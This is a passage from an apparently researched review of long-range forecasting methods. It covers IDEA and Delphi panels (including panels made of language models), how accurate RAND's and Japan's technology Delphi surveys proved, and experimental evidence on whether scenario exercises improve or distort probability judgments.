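The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified Delphi that allows more conversation. Participants research a question, give private estimates, and see how these compare with the rest of the group's. They discuss the evidence and the meaning of the question with a facilitator, then make second private estimates, which the organisers average. Discussion could make participants' errors more alike, so that fewer of them cancel out in the average. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*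 examined this with forecasts of geopolitical events. Estimates became modestly less independent, but improvements in group accuracy made up for it.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, including the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef and wind speed at another. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups and scored the answers when the monitoring data came in. Of the 58 people who stayed for the second round, 44 changed at least one best estimate. Overall accuracy improved for 36 of them and worsened for the other eight.

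The groups gained less from discussion than these figures might suggest. Hemming and colleagues measured accuracy by an error score on which 0 is perfect. In the first round, the median individual scored 0.042 and the median group average 0.032. After discussion, the median group score was 0.027, and six of the eight groups had improved. Averaging therefore reduced the median error about twice as much as discussion did. Every group used the full protocol, so there was no control group for measuring how much people would have improved by reconsidering their answers alone.

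Part of the benefit came from clarifying ambiguous questions. Such clarification could be more valuable in long-range work, because many old forecasts were too vague to check. The study also lends some support to Sackman's doubts about experts. Neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge was meaningfully related to accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not people their peers had recommended.

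### Panels of language models

Researchers have also run Delphi-like panels with large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, in place of people. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) used this approach to forecast the development of generative AI. The hope was that long-term forecasting might one day no longer need human experts. For now, researchers can test such a panel's accuracy only on questions that have already been settled.

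In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three AI models forecast 202 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament. The models made separate forecasts, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and then revised. Schneider and Schramm scored the groups by log loss, which is lower for better forecasts and penalizes confident mistakes heavily. When three different models had the same background information, revising cut the median forecast's log loss from 0.501 to 0.481, or about 4%. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve. Since the copies could also reconsider their forecasts, the gain for mixed groups probably came from seeing a different view. However, the gain is small and was the only statistically significant result among four comparisons, with no adjustment for multiple testing.

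In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) instead gave each model some shared information and some private information that the others could learn about only through deliberation. On two sets of forecasting questions, their system's Brier scores were 13% and 18% better than those of the strongest alternative. When they removed the private information, most of the benefit of deliberating disappeared, as Graefe and Armstrong had expected for people. Schneider and Schramm found no extra benefit from dividing up information, but the information they supplied had not significantly improved the models' first forecasts, so there was probably little worth sharing.

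A language-model panel takes far less time than a human Delphi, which typically runs for three to four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) built panels of five by giving one model five different expert roles. After seeing the results of other AI agents, the panels estimated how often various agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. With the two strongest models, the average estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for a simple guess based on the other agents' average. But the panels answered in a single round, without feedback, so the result supports asking a capable model and averaging its answers but doesn't test whether Delphi's repeated rounds with feedback add anything.

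Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds when they repeated three human-expert studies with panels of language models. The panels mostly came close to the human medians on questions near known figures but diverged from them on longer horizons. When asked how much melting ice sheets would add to sea level by 2300 under strong warming, panels built on two different models gave medians that differed by a factor of 2.6, and nobody can say yet which was more accurate.

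Feedback also made the panels look more certain than they should have. In a study of ransomware risk, five roles played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points in the first round and only 0.5 points after feedback. The same role played by two different models still differed by 4.4 points. A panel built from one model can therefore agree almost completely on an answer that a panel built from another model would not give. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and the disagreement between models, not by the panel's final agreement.

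## How accurate have large Delphi surveys of future technology been?

About 70% of the developments in Japan's early national Delphi surveys have come about at least in part, according to the official count. Mullins used a stricter count for RAND's 1964 survey and found that only about 16% of its forecasts came true near the predicted date. Much of the difference comes from whether the checkers took dates into account. None of the surveys that researchers have checked, including these two, had a comparison group of experts who answered the same questions without Delphi, so the results show how accurate the forecasts were but not whether Delphi improved on what the same experts would have said without it.

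### RAND's 1964 study

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, asked experts about developments up to fifty years ahead. They approached about 150 people, and 82 replied. Just over half of these worked for RAND or advised it, and the rest included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and typically 14 or 15 members replied in each round.

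In the first round, the science panel listed inventions that the world urgently needed and seemed feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer cut the list to 49. In the second round, panellists spread their probabilities for each item over a series of periods. This gave the year by which each panellist thought the item had a 50% chance of having arrived. Later rounds returned to disputed items and gave panellists a summary of the majority view and the dissenters' reasons.

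The panel's median forecast for widespread use of drugs that alter personality moved from 2050 in the second round to 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. But Gordon and Helmer reworded the item between rounds, and some panellists left while others joined, so nobody can tell how much of the 67-year shift came from panellists exchanging reasons.

When panels answered a question more than once, the range covering the middle half of their answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. Even then, it covered on average about as many years as lay between the survey and the predicted date. For an event expected in 2000, the middle half of the answers ran from about 1988 to 2024, so a planner who treated the median as a firm date would have greatly overestimated its precision.

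Gordon and Helmer also combined the forecasts into sketches of the future. In these sketches, there would be a permanent base on the Moon by 1984, and machines would translate languages. By 2000, people would have landed on Mars, fusion would be supplying power, and regional weather control would be past the experimental stage.

Decades later, Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, listed 13 of the forecasts as on target, including oral contraceptives, organ transplants and central data banks. He also listed five big misses, among them fusion power and the Mars landing. He called the review cursory. It was also generous because it ignored dates, so automatic translation counts as a hit even though the panel expected it by 1984.

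The population panel erred in the other direction, expecting 5.1 billion people in 2000, about a billion too few, and about 8 billion in 2100. Bauman (2020) points out in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* that the world had 7.8 billion people by 2020, so the panel's date for 8 billion was about 80 years too late. Gordon and Helmer had noticed that the panel expected much slower growth than past trends implied.

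In four of the five misses on Gordon's list, the experts expected something too soon. Mullins found that the forecasts that came true tended to do so early. These findings are compatible because an average over fulfilled forecasts excludes those still unfulfilled, including the most over-optimistic ones. For example, the panel expected fusion power in 1986, but it has still not arrived and so has no date to include in the average.

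Gordon and Helmer themselves thought that perhaps a majority of their study's questions were ambiguous, that some panellists had answered outside their expertise, and that they should have pressed dissenters harder for their reasons.

### Japan's national surveys

Japan has the longest record of large Delphi surveys. Its government has run one about every five years since 1971, each looking roughly thirty years ahead. Respondents answer two rounds of questions about a long list of "topics", such as a treatment that stops cancer from spreading, and estimate when each will be realised. In 2009, twelve expert panels assembled for the ninth survey graded the topics from the first five surveys as fully realised, partially realised or not realised (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*). They judged about 70% of the topics to be fully or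 partially realised.

The 70% figure depends heavily on the partial cases. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports checks made about twenty years after each survey. The table shows the results and the number of topics.

| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
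| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

After twenty years, about 71% of the surveys' topics had come about at least partly, but only about 18% had done so fully. These averages weight each survey by its number of topics.

The share of fully realised topics fell from 28% to 10% as the lists became harder, so the fall doesn't show that respondents became worse at forecasting. About 24% of the topics in the first survey had short-range forecasts, compared with fewer than 2% in the fifth. Later surveys also had more topics about how widely people would use a technology, which assessors find hard to judge and often mark as partly realised. Grading standards may also have changed. Assessors graded the first and second lists five years apart, and the share of topics they marked as partly realised rose from 36% to 63%.

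A more basic problem is that the 70% figure barely measures the respondents' forecasts. The assessors chose not to compare predicted dates with actual ones, because it is often hard to say exactly when something was realised. The figure therefore shows only the share of listed items that came about, and someone who predicted that all of them would happen would also have scored 70%.

Some evidence suggests that the respondents' answers had predictive value. Topics they expected to be realised early generally had higher realisation rates, and topics they rated as less important had lower ones. The evidence on timing is weaker than it looks, though, because topics with earlier forecast dates also had more time to be realised after those dates.

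Results varied by field. Health, life science, safety and the environment had relatively high realisation rates, and information technology did well even when only full realisation counted. Transport and energy did badly. Technical difficulty was the usual reason for failure, but in the fourth and fifth surveys another technology had made about 30% of the unrealised topics unnecessary. For example, respondents expected a worldwide ISDN network (an early form of digital telephone line) by 2004. People did want international digital connections, as respondents had expected, but they got them through other technologies.

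Yokoo also warns that the surveys may have missed important technologies, and that a median can hide a far-sighted minority. In the sixth survey, experts expected scientists to clone livestock from body cells in 2015. In February 1997, just after the experts had answered, scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep.

Life science in general advanced faster than respondents expected. In the fifth survey, they predicted that 46 life-science topics would be realised after 2010, but assessors judged that 29 of these had already been at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics were realised early. Generous grading may explain some of the early results. Yokoo lists thirteen topics realised more than five years ahead of their predicted dates, including space tourism and artificial intelligence that mimics human thought, and assessors had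 marked all thirteen as only partly realised.

### Realised eventually, or on time?

Forecasts about road traffic control show how much the scoring rule matters. In the first Japanese survey, respondents expected big cities to have a comprehensive system for keeping traffic flowing smoothly by 1983. Respondents in the next four surveys gave dates of 1996, 1997, 1998 and 2003 for similar systems. By 2009, only the version with the 1997 date counted as even partly realised. If Japan's cities get such a system in 2030, all five forecasts would be wrong when scored against their dates but could count as correct under a rule that ignores timing.

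Respondents also kept pushing back the date when they expected a way to stop cancer from spreading. In 1977 they expected one in 1993, 16 years away. In the ninth survey, more than thirty years later, they expected one in 2023, still about 14 years away.

Niyazov and colleagues (2026) found a much lower success rate than the official Japanese assessment did. They judged about 25% of 647 observations on 167 transport topics to be accurate. Part of the difference may be due to the subject, since transport also did badly in the official assessment. The rest probably comes from the treatment of dates. Accuracy was 26.4% for the first round of answers and 23.4% for the second. If Niyazov and colleagues had only checked whether each topic eventually came about, its score would have been the same in both rounds. The predicted dates must therefore have affected the score, whereas Yokoo's assessors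 ignored them.

A rate of 25% on a test of dates is poor, but it should not be compared with an ideal of 100%. If the median is the year by which an event is as likely as not to have happened, about half of the events will happen later than that even when the panel is well calibrated. The share counted as correct then depends on the margin of error the checker allows.

### What the second round changed

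The first-round median is the closest thing these surveys have to a control group, because respondents made those forecasts before seeing any feedback. If feedback improved the forecasts, the second-round median should be more accurate.

In Niyazov and colleagues' data, the second round was three percentage points less accurate than the first, but chance could easily explain the gap. If about half of the 647 observations came from each round, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points, and a gap at least this large would arise by chance nearly four times in ten. This calculation treats the observations as independent, which they aren't, because many of them concern the same topic. A better test would follow each topic from one round to the next and count how many forecasts changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The figures don't show that the second round did harm, but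 they also show no sign of the improvement that Delphi panels usually achieved in the laboratory.

Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that repeating the questions changed some forecasts in a more recent Japanese survey. The median date moved on about 20% of the topics, usually two or three years later. The range of answers narrowed to about five years on about half of the topics. Changes were more common for topics that respondents expected to happen late and for those about putting a technology to use in society.

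The shift towards later dates was probably in the right direction, given how often Japanese respondents have had to postpone their forecasts. But it was only two or three years, and some dates have slipped by twenty or more. The narrowing of answers is less clearly an improvement, since a panel can converge without becoming more accurate. RAND's 1964 panels had at least remained visibly unsure about distant events. The Japanese organisers based the main analysis of their tenth survey on the answers from before the repeat round, because they wanted to keep the variety of opinion.

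### Optimism and desirability

Outside the life sciences, experts in large surveys have more often predicted technologies too early than too late. Brandes (2009), in *The UK technology foresight programme*, found that experts in Britain's national survey had expected two-thirds of the statements to come true by 2004, but only a fraction had by 2006. Kreling (1977), in *Should we trust the oracle?*, asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi to review their own predictions. The forecasts had been over-optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

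A narrower survey did better. In 1987, fifty professionals forecast 31 possible changes in cognitive rehabilitation, which treats problems with memory and thinking after a brain injury. Finley and Parente (2019), in *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, found that the forecasts were right about whether a change would happen about 80% of the time, and that predicted dates were accurate to within one to five years. The wrong forecasts still tended to predict changes that never happened. The dates were also checked against twelve practitioners' recollections, which may not have been exact.

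Parenté and Anderson-Parenté (2011) had earlier checked thirty-year-old forecasts about the mental health profession in a similar way. In both cases the panellists forecast their own line of work, whose institutions they knew and whose practices they could influence. That is probably easier than forecasting when engineers will get fusion to work.

Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, found optimism bias among self-rated top experts in a 1993 German survey and a 1998 Austrian one, meaning that they underestimated the obstacles between an idea and its widespread use. He attributed this to their personal involvement and to their neglect of the difficulties of putting a technology into practice and getting people to adopt it. Top experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. Tichy therefore recommended mixing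 specialists with people who know less about the field.

Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology* after analysing Japan's fifth survey, which had included many people with little expertise in the relevant field. They thought panels of experts alone would be more reliable. Both papers appeared long before most of the forecasts fell due, so neither could settle the question by comparing the forecasts with what happened. Experts may well know more about what is technically possible and still be worse at judging how soon others will pay for it.

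Desirability bias is the tendency to think an event more likely because one wants it to happen. *Desirability bias in foresight* reports that panellists in six Delphi studies consistently gave higher probabilities to developments they wanted than to ones they felt neutral about, and lower probabilities to ones they didn't want. The gap shrank over the rounds but did not always disappear. Some of it may be justified, since people put money and effort into things they want. But if a whole panel wants the same outcome, everyone errs in the same direction, so averaging can't remove the error and feedback from like-minded colleagues may not either.

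Respondents may also have practical reasons to give an early date. Gordon and Helmer recognised that a panellist might try to influence the future rather than predict it. The temptation is presumably stronger in national surveys, because governments use them to plan research, and scientists who depend on public money have little reason to sound pessimistic about their own field. If officials then fund the topics that respondents favoured, some of the predicted developments will happen partly because of the survey. Japan's 70% could include successes of this kind, which would show that the survey was useful for planning but not that its forecasts were accurate.

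### How well the organisers ran them

Large surveys also differ from the Delphi procedure that works best in experiments. Belton, Cuhls and Wright (2022), in *A critical evaluation of 42, large‐scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys*, assessed surveys averaging about 2,000 participants, with up to about 450 questions. Organisers rarely asked respondents to explain their answers, and when they did, they had problems summarising and presenting the explanations between rounds. Belton and colleagues also found faults in the numerical feedback and the reporting of final results. They suspect politics is partly to blame, because sponsors want to show that many experts took part.

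People who face several hundred questions have little time to write out reasons for their answers, and even less to read other people's. Yet in laboratory studies, panellists became more accurate mainly by seeing each other's reasons rather than the average answers. The national surveys' poor record on dates may therefore be a better guide to the accuracy of mass questionnaires than to that of small panels that discuss a few questions in depth. RAND's own panels weaken this defence, because they had only about fifteen members each and exchanged some reasons, but most of their forecasts were still wrong.

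## Does working through scenarios make probability judgments better or worse?

People in a scenario exercise revise their estimates after imagining in some detail how an outcome could come about, whereas Delphi panellists revise theirs after seeing what other people think. In one large randomised test, a 45-minute lesson in scenario thinking made forecasts of events a few months ahead slightly more accurate. In most other experiments, scenarios made people more confident, made them less accurate or had no measurable effect.

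### Why scenarios might help

When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true figure, the range is usually too narrow. *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) reviews several explanations for this overconfidence. People may start from their best guess and not move far enough from it, or they may be unable to think of reasons the outcome would fall outside their range.

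A scenario can give people a reason they lacked to revise an estimate. Suppose a manager expects to sell between 90,000 and 110,000 phones next year, then reads a scenario in which the only supplier of a key part goes out of business. The manager now has a reason to lower the bottom of the range. Similarly, someone who gives an event a 5% chance because they can't see how it would happen may raise that figure after reading a believable account of how it could.

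### Why scenarios might hurt

The same story can also make an outcome seem likelier than it is, because each added detail can make a scenario more convincing while making it less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging a detailed description more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. A war between two countries over water can't be more likely than a war between them for any reason, because every water war is also a war. But the dispute over water gives the war a cause, which makes the story easier to believe.

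The effect builds up over a long story. Suppose a scenario about fusion power has ten steps, from a successful prototype to the hundredth commercial plant, and each step has a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 (ten times) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

A reader who finds every step very likely may conclude that the whole story is very likely too, when its chance is about 35%. Each step would need a chance of about 99% for the whole story to have a 90% chance. Fusion could also reach a hundredth plant by some route other than the one in this story, so the chance of that outcome is at least 35% and may be much higher.

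Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, describes a related problem. It holds that people judge a description of an event by how much evidence comes to mind for it, which the theory calls its support, *s*. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Breaking a description into specific parts tends to bring more evidence to mind, so the parts together have more support than the whole had. Suppose a forecaster gives a country a 20% chance of breaking up, because "breaks up" has a support of 2 and "stays together" has 8. An exercise then has the forecaster imagine three ways the country could break up, each with a support of 1.5. Their combined support is 4.5, so the forecaster's estimate rises to 4.5 / 12.5, or 36%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about the country.

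If the forecaster instead judges each route separately against "anything else", and "anything else" still has a support of 8, each route gets just under 16%. Those three figures and the original 80% for staying together add up to about 127%, although only one of the four outcomes can happen.

The helpful and harmful effects look the same to the person doing the exercise, since both make a neglected outcome seem more likely. Listing the routes to a break-up corrected a mistake if the true chance was 36%, but created one if it was 20%. Researchers can tell which happened only by scoring many forecasts against outcomes. They can check coherence, meaning agreement with the rules of probability, immediately, because a total of 127% is wrong whatever happens to the country.

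### Experts whose probabilities added up to 158%

In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock described scenario exercises he had run with political experts, including one about whether Canada would disintegrate and another about the Japanese economy. According to an account on the economics website Econlib, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158%.

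A bettor who acted on those figures would lose money whatever happened. If each ticket paid $100 when its outcome occurred, the bettor would consider $158 a fair price for a full set, but exactly one ticket would pay out.

Tetlock's explanation is that the experts found it harder to keep other possibilities in mind as they moved from the vague idea of Canada disintegrating to specific sequences, such as Quebec seceding and Alberta flirting with the United States, where "the images are vivid, the plotlines plausible". LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, adds that more detailed scenarios made the problem worse. Scenarios of change also inflated probabilities more than scenarios in which things stayed the same.

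The exercises inflated the probability judgments of experts on the topic more than those of non-specialists, perhaps because experts could fill in a story more easily. Tetlock called experts who draw on many ideas and criticise their own views "foxes", and those who apply one big theory to everything "hedgehogs". Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but the exercises inflated their probabilities more, especially when they were working in their own specialism. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss the unusual scenarios, which in this case protected them.

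Scaling the probabilities back to a total of 100% fixes the problem only if the exercise inflated them all in proportion. In a made-up example, an expert starts with 70% for Canada staying whole, 20% for losing one province and 10% for falling apart. After the exercise the figures are 79%, 47% and 32%, which add up to 158%. Dividing each by 1.58 gives 50%, 30% and 20%. The new figures add up to 100%, but the chance of some kind of break-up has risen from 30% to 50%. If Canada stays whole, the expert's Brier score worsens from 0.14 to 0.38.

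Some of Tetlock's experts made a similar correction. When he pointed out the error, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities from the exercise. LeCompte reports "limited evidence" that the exercises made forecasts less accurate, especially those of foxes.

The evidence on accuracy is limited because it comes from very few outcomes. The experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, but Quebec voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by only about one percentage point. If the vote had gone the other way, the exercise might have looked like a success. The finding about coherence is much stronger because it doesn't depend on which events happened.

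Tetlock also found that taking experts back to conditions before an event partly corrected their tendency to remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were. But when he asked them to imagine alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to far more than 100%.

### Wider ranges or higher confidence?

In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), the business scholar Paul Schoemaker found that MBA students gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, which is the effect that advocates of scenario planning hope for. The students forecast quantities such as profit margin or market share for strategic issues they chose themselves. The paper reports two experiments on people's confidence ranges and two on the coherence of their beliefs.

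Wider ranges are an improvement only if they contain the true figure about as often as the forecaster claims, and a change in width can't show whether they do. The experiments also had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges only because they spent longer thinking about the question.

Schoemaker accepted that scenarios exploit the conjunction fallacy. He thought they might help psychologically by using one bias to counteract another, with believable stories making people less sure of their usual view. This could work, but the two biases may differ in size. The scenarios seem to have affected Tetlock's experts much more than was needed to correct for being too sure of their usual view.

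Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, asked 186 participants to forecast quantities fifty years ahead, such as the world's population and the murder rate in Chicago. Participants first read one scenario, two conflicting scenarios or, in the control group, none. Those who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. Reading two conflicting scenarios did not make people less confident than reading one, although people often write several scenarios to prevent overconfidence in a single forecast.

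These results conflict less than they seem to, because the clearest disagreement is between two different measures. Schoemaker's finding was about the ranges people gave. Kuhn and Sniezek measured confidence ratings separately from ranges, and found that the number and type of scenarios affected the ranges. People can feel surer that they understand a subject while also accepting that the figure might vary more.

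In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) suggest two other reasons for the difference: Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew more about their topics. Phadnis and colleagues searched the literature and found only three experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgment, and all three used students.

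They therefore ran workshops in which transport executives and planners used several scenarios to assess American infrastructure projects over thirty years. At an ocean port, the experts changed about 70% of their 285 judgments, either in their advice or in how sure they were of it. Yet average confidence barely moved, from 0.811 to 0.814. At a state transport department, they changed 55% of 343 judgments, and again overall confidence did not shift significantly. Scenarios may make some people surer and others less sure, with little effect on the average. These workshops had no control group either, and confidence that a state should build a railway is not quite the same as confidence in a forecast.

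None of these studies compared the forecasts with what later happened. Some of Kuhn and Sniezek's forecasts will not fall due until the 2040s.

### Scenarios as forecast advice

Organisations often give forecasters scenarios that somebody else wrote. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice* (2013), Önkal, Sayim and Gönül studied scenarios as a way for forecast producers to communicate with users. Goodwin and colleagues report that scenarios in this study made people more confident in forecasts they gave as ranges. In a 1987 experiment by Schnaars and Topol, participants who received optimistic, pessimistic and middle-ground scenarios became more confident in their single-figure forecasts but no more accurate.

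Goodwin and colleagues found that scenarios could reduce accuracy. They gave 68 business students charts of demand for six phones and tablets over the past twenty weeks, and asked them to forecast demand for the next week. Some students saw only the charts. The others also received an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, written in either mild or strong language.

| Information | Students | Average error (units) |
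|---|---|---|
| Charts only | 23 | 16.9 |
| Charts and mild scenarios | 23 | 24.3 |
| Charts and strong scenarios | 22 | 23.4 |

A commercial forecasting program that used only the charts had an average error of 10.7 units. The scenarios did not reduce overconfidence either. Students in all three groups greatly underestimated how much demand varied. Yet those who received scenarios gave them an average rating of 4.3 out of 5 for usefulness in making forecasts.

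The scenarios seem to have done harm because students paid attention to one and ignored the other. If demand had just risen above its average, students appeared to believe the optimistic scenario and discount the pessimistic one. Even without scenarios, they gave too much weight to the latest week. The researchers had created each chart by adding random noise to a constant demand of 125 units, so the latest week should not have affected forecasts at all. But for every unit by which that week differed from the average, forecasts for the steadier products moved about 1.1 units without scenarios and about 1.5 units with them.

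This design makes the error easy to measure, but it gives scenarios no chance to help. With demand fixed at 125, no story about suppliers or customers could contain useful information, so paying attention to one could only make people do worse. Outside the experiment, a warning that a supplier is in trouble may well be worth acting on. The experiment shows that people find it hard to ignore a useless scenario, and that presenting the opposite scenario doesn't cancel its effect.

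Adding a second scenario can even strengthen the effect of the first. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019) reports two experiments in which people forecast product demand and a stock market index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Those who had also seen the opposite scenario gave more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them, although it should not have changed their forecasts for the first. A planner who looked only at the gap between the best-case and worst-case forecasts might think the scenarios had made people properly uncertain, when they had made people too sure of what would happen in each case.

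People may respond differently to scenarios they write themselves. Goodwin and colleagues cite research in which people who wrote their own scenarios found them more believable and were less overconfident. But the conjunction fallacy could also explain the greater believability, and Tetlock's experts also imagined many of the possibilities themselves.

### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

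Mellers and colleagues provide better evidence on accuracy, because they assigned people at random in a forecasting tournament and scored hundreds of forecasters against real events. In the first year, each of the nine conditions paired one kind of training (none, a scenario lesson or a probability lesson) with one way of working (alone, alone but able to see others' forecasts, or in a team of up to 25).

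The first year's scores covered 85 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Over both years of the tournament, questions stayed open for 2 to 418 days, about three months on average. Forecasters could update their answers until a question closed.

The scenario lesson taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. The probability lesson taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from several sources and watch for overconfidence. People who took the scenario lesson made better probability judgments than people with no training (p < 0.001), and those who took the probability lesson did better than those who took the scenario lesson (p = 0.026).

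The evidence that training helps is stronger than the evidence that the probability lesson works better than the scenario lesson. A later analysis by members of the same research group included only people who had worked alone and answered more than 30 questions. In that smaller sample, both lessons improved scores by 10–11%.

Mellers and colleagues also reported Brier scores, where lower is better, at different stages of questions that stayed open at least a month. The table averages their first-year scores over the three ways of working.

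| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario lesson | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability lesson | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Most of the gain from the scenario lesson came in the first week, when forecasters knew least about how a question would turn out. The probability lesson helped throughout. These comparisons are rough because forecasters chose which questions to answer and the averages don't adjust for their difficulty.

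The result supports scenario training, but it doesn't show that writing stories improves forecasts. The lesson also warned people against predicting too much change, writing incoherent scenarios and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, which are the errors Tetlock's exercises had produced. The benefit could have come from imagining more futures, from the warnings or from both. Separating these effects would require one group that only wrote scenarios and another that only received the warnings. Mellers and colleagues also didn't repeat the scenario lesson on its own in the second year, because they kept only the approaches that had worked best.

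One question from the first year shows why people want scenarios. It asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such events happened, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted as such a clash. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Someone who had imagined a fishing dispute turning violent might have kept their estimate higher. But a forecaster who kept estimates higher for every quiet stretch of sea by imagining such disputes would usually have been wrong.

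### What teams added

Working in teams also improved accuracy, but in a different pattern, with the advantage growing over the life of a question. Among people without training, the average score in a question's first week was 0.44 for those working alone and 0.42 for those in teams. By the last week, the averages were 0.31 and 0.22. Team members could share news articles and criticise one another's reasoning, which probably became more useful as news came in. They had also been taught how to work as a group, so discussion may not explain all of the improvement.

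In the second year, Mellers and colleagues put the 60 best forecasters into five elite teams. These "superforecasters" averaged 0.25 in the first week, compared with about 0.39 for ordinary teams, and 0.07 in the last week, compared with 0.16. They also made 7.8 predictions per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. Because the researchers had selected them for their earlier accuracy, the comparison shows that skill lasted from one year to the next, but not how much working in elite teams added to it.

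The scoring rule could also have favoured some groups. It averaged a person's errors from the day of their first forecast, so someone who waited until the answer was nearly clear would score well. Mellers and colleagues adjusted for when people first answered and how often they updated, and found that both lessons and teamwork still helped. In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) rescored all four years of the wider tournament with a rule that penalises later errors more heavily. They concluded that probability training and teams may not improve foresight when timing counts in this way. So the benefits of training and teamwork, which had looked the most secure, depend partly on how researchers define a good forecast.

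### A newer trial with businesses

Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, tested scenario thinking on business owners who were forecasting their own sales. Over five years they collected forecasts from more than 6,000 American firms, most of them small, and compared these with payment records. Only 18% of the owners' forecasts for the next three months came within 10% of actual sales, and the owners acted as if sales varied about half as much as they really did.

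In two of the ten survey rounds, the researchers randomly assigned some firms to consider scenarios before forecasting. The idea came from research on superforecasters, which suggests that good forecasters think about best and worst cases first. Considering scenarios had no measurable effect on bias, overconfidence or accuracy.

This was a fairly direct test of the claim that scenarios correct overconfidence, and the results did not support it. The exercise was probably light, though, since the whole survey took only 10–12 minutes. Training in forecasting had no measurable effect on these firms either, so small-business owners may be harder to help than volunteers who sign up for a forecasting tournament. A full-day workshop might do more, but that would need to be tested against a control group.

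### From months to decades

The randomised experiments that scored accuracy used forecasts of between a week and a little over a year ahead. Those with horizons of thirty or fifty years measured only confidence. Nobody has randomly assigned people to use scenarios for forecasts ten or more years ahead and then checked those forecasts against the outcomes.

Scenarios may help more at long range. The tournament's scenario lesson helped most when forecasters had the least information, and a forecaster looking twenty years ahead has even less information and more outcomes to overlook. A long horizon does not by itself make forecasting hopeless, since Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons were almost as accurate at 25 years as at 5.

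The reasons for concern seem stronger. A story about 2050 needs more steps than a story about next spring, which widens the gap between how likely it sounds and how likely it is. Technology scenarios are usually about change, and scenarios of change inflated probabilities most in Tetlock's exercises. In large Delphi surveys, experts outside the life sciences already tended to expect new technologies too early, so vivid stories could easily make their forecasts worse. Tournament forecasters also saw their scores and could learn from their mistakes within months, which someone forecasting 2050 can't do.

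Many scenario planners would reply that they never ask for probabilities. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) write that scenario planners believe the future has too many possibilities for anyone to judge more than their plausibility, while forecasters think they can estimate the odds. Tetlock and Scoblic propose combining the two approaches. Leaving out the numbers does not solve the problem, because readers still form a sense of what is likely. Kuhn and Sniezek's participants became more confident just from reading scenarios.

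A simple precaution is to collect participants' probabilities before they see any scenarios and again afterwards, with "none of these" as one of the options. If the total has grown well past 100%, the organisers will know immediately that the scenarios have inflated people's judgments. If the total is still 100% but the individual probabilities have changed, the organisers can score both sets once the outcomes are known.

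## Do scenarios lead to better plans, and have they covered what happened?

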